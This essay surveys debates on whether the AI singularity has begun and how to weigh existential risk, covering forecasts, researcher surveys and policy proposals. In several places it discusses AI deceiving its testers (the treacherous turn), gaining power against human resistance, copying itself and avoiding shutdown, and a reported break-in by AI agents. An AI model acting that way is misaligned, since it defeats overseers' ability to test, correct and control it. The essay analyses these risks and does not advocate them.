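Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk have both said that the singularity is already here. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote *When AI builds itself*, leaned toward the same view in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund. Gary Marcus rejected the claim in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. Other doubters include Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind took a middle position, saying the world is in the "foothills" of the singularity. Huang profits from enthusiasm about AI as much as Altman does, so commercial interest alone cannot explain who takes which side.

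The singularity has not begun by Vinge's definition, which requires minds that surpass human ones. AI systems have outdone mathematicians on some famous problems, but METR found that they still could not do the most important parts of AI research by themselves.

Kurzweil's test for a singularity is whether technology has irreversibly transformed human life. Some Anthropic employees might say it has transformed theirs. One employee quoted in the company's June report had not written any code for about five months. But US productivity is still growing at an ordinary rate, and most people's lives have changed much less than a programmer's.

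If the singularity is the intelligence explosion itself, nobody knows yet whether it has begun. AI is very probably speeding up AI research, but one year of data cannot show whether the speedup will sustain itself. Hassabis's image of the foothills fits fairly well, since a walker there knows that the ground is rising but may not be able to see how high it goes. Marcus's objections about the Hugging Face break-in are about whether people have lost control of AI, and none of these three definitions requires a loss of control.

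Altman's claim is harder to test. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay, he wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and called the help that AI gives its developers "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". According to general relativity, someone who fell through the event horizon of a very large black hole would notice nothing special at that moment. Likewise, the fact that life in 2026 still feels ordinary does not refute Altman. The image does imply that there is no way back, but the AI Futures Project and Christiano both condition their forecasts on nobody deliberately slowing AI development, which assumes that people still could.

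## How the two sides weigh existential risk

Neither unpredictability nor rapid self-improvement by itself makes a superintelligence catastrophic, so the argument for catastrophe needs further premises. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) are the best-known attempts to supply them.

### From unforeseen means to catastrophe

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar John Danaher reduces Bostrom's argument to three premises. First, the first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, or enough power to shape the future whatever anyone else did. Second, almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so the machine would not necessarily be kind. Third, most goals would give it reasons to gather resources, under the thesis of instrumental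 convergence. Bostrom concludes that the outcome "could easily" be human extinction, because people consist of usable atoms and depend on many other resources.

Yudkowsky and Soares are far more certain, and they say more about where bad goals would come from. They argue that developers do not choose the goals a trained system ends up with, and they compare training to evolution. Evolution favored ancestors who ate energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost no energy. Nobody studying early humans could have predicted that.

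Combined with unpredictability, the argument runs:

1. A powerful system's goals will differ at least slightly from those its makers intended.
2. Pursuing those goals to the full would do people great harm.
3. The makers cannot list every harmful means in advance, so their prohibitions will miss some.
4. The system will be able to use one of these means despite human resistance.
5. Nobody will be able to undo the result.

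Suppose a hospital tells an AI system to reduce the number of recorded infections, which is almost what the hospital wants. The hospital forbids the system to falsify records or turn patients away, so the system orders fewer tests. The doctors would probably notice within months and forbid that too. Most engineering works this way, and people learn from each failure what to fix. Step 5 would make a superintelligence different. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a superintelligence to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot repair after launch. Developers can safely test an AI system only while it is too weak to take over, but they need to know how it will behave once it is strong enough.

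Unpredictability directly supports only step 3, because people cannot forbid something they cannot imagine, such as an air conditioner in a household that has no concept of one. Emergent misalignment gives step 1 some support, but that surprise came from the complexity of training, not from superior intelligence. Steps 2 and 4 are predictions about the machine, so unpredictability makes them harder to defend. They need separate arguments, such as instrumental convergence for step 2 and rapid growth in ability for step 4. Step 5 mostly follows from step 4, since a system that can overcome resistance once can presumably stop people from reversing the result.

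A slightly wrong goal need not be deadly. A machine that promoted human flourishing but undervalued music would make the world duller without wiping people out. Other small errors in a goal have large effects when a powerful system pursues that goal without limit. With enough power, the hospital's system could keep recorded infections at zero by ensuring that there were never any patients. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something like this from nearly any goal that training would produce, while Thorstad is more optimistic about training.

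### Doomsayers and sceptical theists

Bostrom argues that a system could behave well in thousands of trials in an isolated environment and still be unsafe to release. In what he calls the treacherous turn, an unfriendly system that understood its situation would behave well during the trials and reveal its real goals only when "human opposition is ineffectual".

Danaher compares this answer to an argument in the philosophy of religion. Some philosophers argue that a good and all-powerful God would not allow pointless suffering, yet some suffering looks pointless, such as that of a deer dying unseen in a forest fire. Sceptical theists reply that God may have reasons that human minds are too limited to understand, so suffering that seems pointless may not be. Bostrom likewise rejects an inference from how things seem to how they are, because the machine may have plans that people cannot follow.

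The theists' reply creates two problems. If people cannot tell which suffering serves a greater good, someone who finds an injured child in the woods cannot be sure that helping is right. Danaher also cites the philosopher Lovering, who argued that sceptical theism undermines every argument for God's existence, because each relies on a claim about what God would do.

Danaher sees a similar problem with the treacherous turn. If a machine could hide its intelligence, then one of today's systems might already be doing so, and he gives Google's self-driving car and IBM's Watson as possible examples. People could dismiss this as absurd and go back to trusting careful tests, or they could take it seriously, in which case they should arguably shut down all AI research. Danaher does not choose between these responses, but he notes that suspicion is more reasonable about a machine than about God,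 because trials in an artificial environment reveal less about a machine than the whole of creation would reveal about God.

Lovering's point also applies to existential risk. If humans cannot understand a superintelligence's conduct, nobody can say with confidence that it would wipe people out.

The best reply is that the argument for doom requires much less scepticism about prediction than this. Vingean uncertainty is compatible with confidence about results, so someone who cannot predict how a machine would gather resources can still expect it to gather them.

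The treacherous turn also undermines only the evidence from tests that a deceptive system can recognise and fake. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a system is dangerous, and a safe system would always pass your test. If a dangerous system would not recognise the test and would pass 1% of the time, a pass lowers the probability of danger to about 0.25%. If it would recognise the test and pass 99% of the time, a pass lowers the probability only to about 19.8%. Tests that a deceptive system could not recognise or fake, perhaps of its internal workings, would still be informative.

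In the same calculation, passing the test never makes the system look more dangerous than before. The possibility of a treacherous turn removes a reason for reassurance without adding a reason for fear, so the original 20% needs a separate justification. The reply therefore supports serious concern much better than near-certainty. Being almost sure of catastrophe requires knowing a good deal about the goals that training will produce, and Yudkowsky and Soares say developers do not have that knowledge.

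The objection that existential risk from AI is absurd has become weaker. In 2015 it was silly to suspect Watson of secretly waiting for a chance to act, but by 2026 OpenAI was testing a model's alignment before letting its own staff use it.

### Whether the risk depends on a singularity

Thorstad argues that doubt about explosive growth should lower concern about existential risk, because Bostrom's argument relies on such growth in two ways. If one system became superintelligent within days, rivals and governments would have no time to respond. The system would also need enormous growth to gain powers that nobody could resist.

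Several philosophers and researchers have argued for existential risk without assuming an intelligence explosion. Thorstad welcomes this but thinks their arguments face three problems. First, if powerful systems emerge slowly, competitors can catch up and people can learn from early failures. Second, if the systems are less powerful, proponents have to explain how they could destroy humanity. Joseph Carlsmith's argument relies on abilities such as hacking, making money, influencing people and gaining access to weapons. Thorstad points out that even using every existing nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. Third, a more distant threat is less urgent, since safety research on today's systems may not apply to later ones and future generations will know more.

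The power hurdle seems the hardest to clear. The urgency hurdle has become somewhat easier to clear since Thorstad wrote, because even a relative skeptic such as Erdil expects full automation around 2040. A commenter on the *Summary* of Thorstad's paper adds that machines might transform the world by doing orders of magnitude more intellectual work than people, even if they were not orders of magnitude more intelligent.

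*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a route to existential catastrophe that requires neither an intelligence explosion nor a single dominant machine. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. As AI systems take over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes *Gradual Disempowerment* as describing many societal systems "each individually moving away from human influence and control". Oil-funded states are a partial comparison, because a government that does not need to tax its citizens can more easily ignore them.

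Thorstad's doubts about growth hardly weaken this argument, though it does require machines that can replace people in most work. His point that slow change gives people time to react is a stronger objection. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that any company or country that kept people in charge at a higher cost would lose out to competitors. Still, the loss of control would have to become permanent to count as an existential catastrophe, and voters could reverse it for as long as they had real power. But they might not notice how much power they had lost until it was too late to use what remained.

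People who doubt that there will be a singularity can still worry about more ordinary risks from AI. Gary Marcus does not expect a singularity soon, but he signed the March 2023 open letter that asked AI developers to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. An unreliable system that controls part of a power grid can do harm even if it is not very intelligent. The risk of such accidents is a good reason for regulation, but they would rarely threaten humanity as a whole.

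Recent forecasts suggest that the speed of progress matters a great deal but is not the only source of danger. For Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The median answers were:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
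|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The risk by 2100 is four-fifths lower in the slow scenario, as Thorstad would expect, but it is still 2%. Part of that 2% may come from an intelligence explosion later in the century, which slow progress up to 2030 does not rule out. The question sets a lower bar than extinction, but it misses some existential catastrophes, such as a permanent loss of control that kills nobody.

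### Eight weeks of argument

The largest disagreements could simply come from people not listening to one another. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 by bringing together 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 who were skeptical. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, and most or all of them came through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, or through the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.

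The skeptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading background material, arguing online and by video, and making forecasts. They also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds about the risk by 2100. The median skeptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

At the start, the median skeptic put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so persuasion doesn't explain all of even this small change.

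The project counted only extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A worldwide tyranny or a comfortable but powerless humanity would not have counted. Questions this narrow tend to produce lower estimates than questions about disempowerment.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88%. But their median estimates of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop lethal goals, how hard it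 would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

These differences reflected different starting points. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group looked to the history of intelligent species, since the arrival of humans on most continents led to the extinction of many large mammals. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the skeptics distrusted.

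That last difference can greatly change the final estimate. Someone who gives each of the five steps from unforeseen means to catastrophe a 72% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at about 20%. Someone who gives each step 26% arrives at about 0.12%. Much smaller disagreements about the steps can therefore produce an almost 170-fold disagreement about the conclusion. For the same reason, refuting one step rarely brings the two sides close together. The calculation ignores other routes to catastrophe, and neither group made its forecast this way.

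One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that an AI system had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, the institute expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2. The skeptics said real demonstrations of such abilities would move them more than theory would. The break-in at Hugging Face comes closer to such a demonstration than anything available in 2023, although OpenAI could still shut its agents down.

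The two groups' estimates were much closer for the next thousand years. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make people's lives very unhappy in that time. The skeptics also took the risk this century seriously, despite their low estimates. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

Past accuracy does not yet show which side to trust. In the Forecasting Research Institute's larger 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. But across all participants, the institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about existential risk. Most of these questions were not about AI, which weakens the result as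 evidence about AI forecasting.

### What surveys of researchers show

In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median was 5%, but a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports a median of 5% for three wordings of the question and 10% for a fourth.

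Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main professional association, refused to take part in the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his complaint that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already feared AI. If others refused for the same reason, the survey may have overestimated concern.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, tried to avoid this problem by asking an open question. In mid-2024 they asked more than 4,000 researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk and 4% alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence.

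This conclusion goes beyond their data, because the two surveys are compatible. A homeowner may think there is a 5% chance that the house will burn down one day and still worry most about the mortgage. Similarly, many researchers seem to think an AI catastrophe is possible, but few have it as their main worry. That may have changed since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

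Estimates can depend more on who is asked than on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, using a version of the AI Impacts question, and found a median answer of around 50%. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most. Lists of famous individuals' estimates are even less representative. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives figures from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99.9% for Yampolskiy, and warns that the people listed do not all mean the same thing by "doom".

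Asking AI systems instead of people does not solve the problem. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers' answers. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, so the answers probably reflect an average of what people had written. Kauk warns that chatbots may give users the impression of a consensus that does not exist among humans.

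Some of the large risk percentages in the news are for disasters that humanity would survive. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that, if current practices continue, experts give 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. "Catastrophic" there can mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

By late 2026 some people with access to unreleased AI systems had become more alarmed. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Their access makes such warnings worth hearing, but nobody has a record of predicting catastrophes.

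### Rules for weighing a risk nobody can measure

Probabilities work well when only chance is involved, as with a fair die, but with AI risk, ignorance matters more than chance. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die that you have only partly seen. One side has a star, two do not, and you know nothing about the other three. If someone asks how confident you should be that a star will come up, 1/6 is a reasonable answer. If they ask whether a star could come up, you might answer 4/6. Skeptics tend to count only the dangers for which there is good evidence, like the side with a visible star, while concerned people also count those that nobody can rule out. Two people with the same evidence can therefore report very different probabilities.

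#### Expected value

The most common way to weigh an unlikely disaster is to multiply its probability by the number of lives at stake. With eight billion people alive, even the skeptics' 0.12% gives an expected 9.6 million deaths, and the concerned group's 20% gives 1.6 billion.

Whether to spend money on the risk depends on how much the spending would reduce it. Suppose a $1 billion programme would remove a hundredth of the risk, whatever its size. On the concerned group's estimate, the programme would save an expected 16 million lives at about $60 each. On the skeptics' estimate, it would save an expected 96,000 lives at about $10,000 each, which is more than the very roughly $5,000 it costs to save a life by distributing mosquito nets against malaria. Nobody knows whether a hundredth is realistic, and if the programme did not work at all, spending the money on nets would save more lives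 whichever estimate is right.

Bostrom would object that extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. If those generations count as much as people alive today, the programme is better than the nets even on the skeptics' estimate. But the same reasoning would favour spending to prevent a danger with a one-in-a-trillion chance if enough people could live in the future, and such tiny probabilities are usually little more than guesses. As a compromise, Danaher suggests ignoring infinitesimal probabilities but accepts that a risk of 5% or 10% may be enough to justify action. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether the skeptics' 0.12% is high enough.

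Some people judge a risk by whether its probability exceeds a threshold, rather than by multiplying its probability by its harm. One skeptic in the adversarial collaboration thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same response, because both were "too damn high". People who reason this way can agree on policy while disagreeing greatly about probability.

#### Burden of proof and precaution

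Thorstad places the burden of proof on people who predict explosive growth. Many people concerned about existential risk place it on developers, who they think should have to show that a system is safe before building or releasing it. These demands are compatible because Thorstad's is about what to believe, while the other is about what to allow. A drug regulator, for example, can refuse to approve an untested medicine without believing that it is poisonous.

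Precaution can also do harm, since a regulator that refuses every medicine will let people die of curable diseases. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. Delaying it by a year would then result in 6 million deaths that it could have prevented. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. That is a tiny part of the 20% risk estimated by the concerned group but more than half of the skeptics' 0.12%, so both groups could follow the same rule and reach opposite conclusions about a pause.

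#### Present harms

O'Donovan and colleagues want policymakers and researchers to concentrate on harms that already trouble the public instead of speculating about future ones. Thorstad notes that belief in a singularity helped shift donations from global health to preventing AI catastrophe. If the belief is wrong, poor people have lost aid because of it.

It is less clear that concern about distant risks distracts people from present ones. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten Americans think it very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many say the same about protecting workers. Some measures also help with both kinds of risk. For example, an independent tester with good access to a model can look for both racial bias and deception.

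### The policies each side favours

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development, though he opposes a general pause. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined legislation for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

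The waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement. If each round of improvement takes a year, a 60-day wait makes little difference, but if a round takes a month, the wait triples its length. It would therefore slow an intelligence explosion far more than it would slow ordinary progress, which should make it easier for a skeptic to accept. But two or three months may not be long enough for testers to understand a system that hides its abilities.

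David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets rules that serve its own interests, Axios reported in December. The charge is plausible up to a point, because a rich company can afford tests and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can. But the plan applies to the leading developers, including Anthropic, and a company's motives do not show whether the danger is real. Trump himself objects that China would gain an advantage if American companies slowed down.

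Anthropic's critics on the other side think it is doing too little. A statement released on 18 November condemned the company for warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. The statement calls on people to reject Anthropic's "reckless bid for technological dominance", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Anthropic's filing to sell shares says that Claude writes over 90% of its own code. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the company, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, wants Anthropic to stop pursuing self-improvement immediately and to push for a law that makes its competitors stop too.

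Anthropic has long argued that it is better to have cautious developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. That defence works only if Anthropic's presence makes its rivals more careful, and its critics think it has made them faster. But the institute, one of those critics, overstates the case when it writes that "experts agree" self-improvement will rapidly create uncontrollable systems, since no survey of researchers described here shows such agreement. Steven Pinker, who dismissed the singularity in 2008, also signed the statement, so people can evidently oppose the race without accepting the case for an intelligence explosion.

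The people most worried about existential risk want governments to prevent superintelligence for now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the race would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. Such an agreement would address Trump's worry about China if China joined and inspectors could detect cheating. It would also delay any good a superintelligence might do, but supporters accept this delay because they think humanity might not recover from a first failure.

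In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should make society resilient to many kinds of failure and misuse instead of trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Their proposals include better defences against cyberattacks, incident reporting, and whistleblower protection. They warn that strict control would concentrate power and create single points of failure. For example, if only three companies may hold a powerful model and someone steals it, people outside those companies will have had little practice defending against it.

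Resilience is useful whether or not a singularity comes. Hospitals with good backups recover faster from damage by a careless employee, a criminal or a rogue AI. But resilience relies on people surviving the first failure and learning from it, and Yudkowsky and Soares reject that assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that there is no good evidence that a machine could cause a failure people would not survive, and that drastic restrictions to guard against one would certainly do harm. A government that is unsure who is right could strengthen its defences now and set limits on training that apply only when tests reveal particular dangerous abilities. But it would have to trust those tests, and the treacherous turn is a reason to doubt them.
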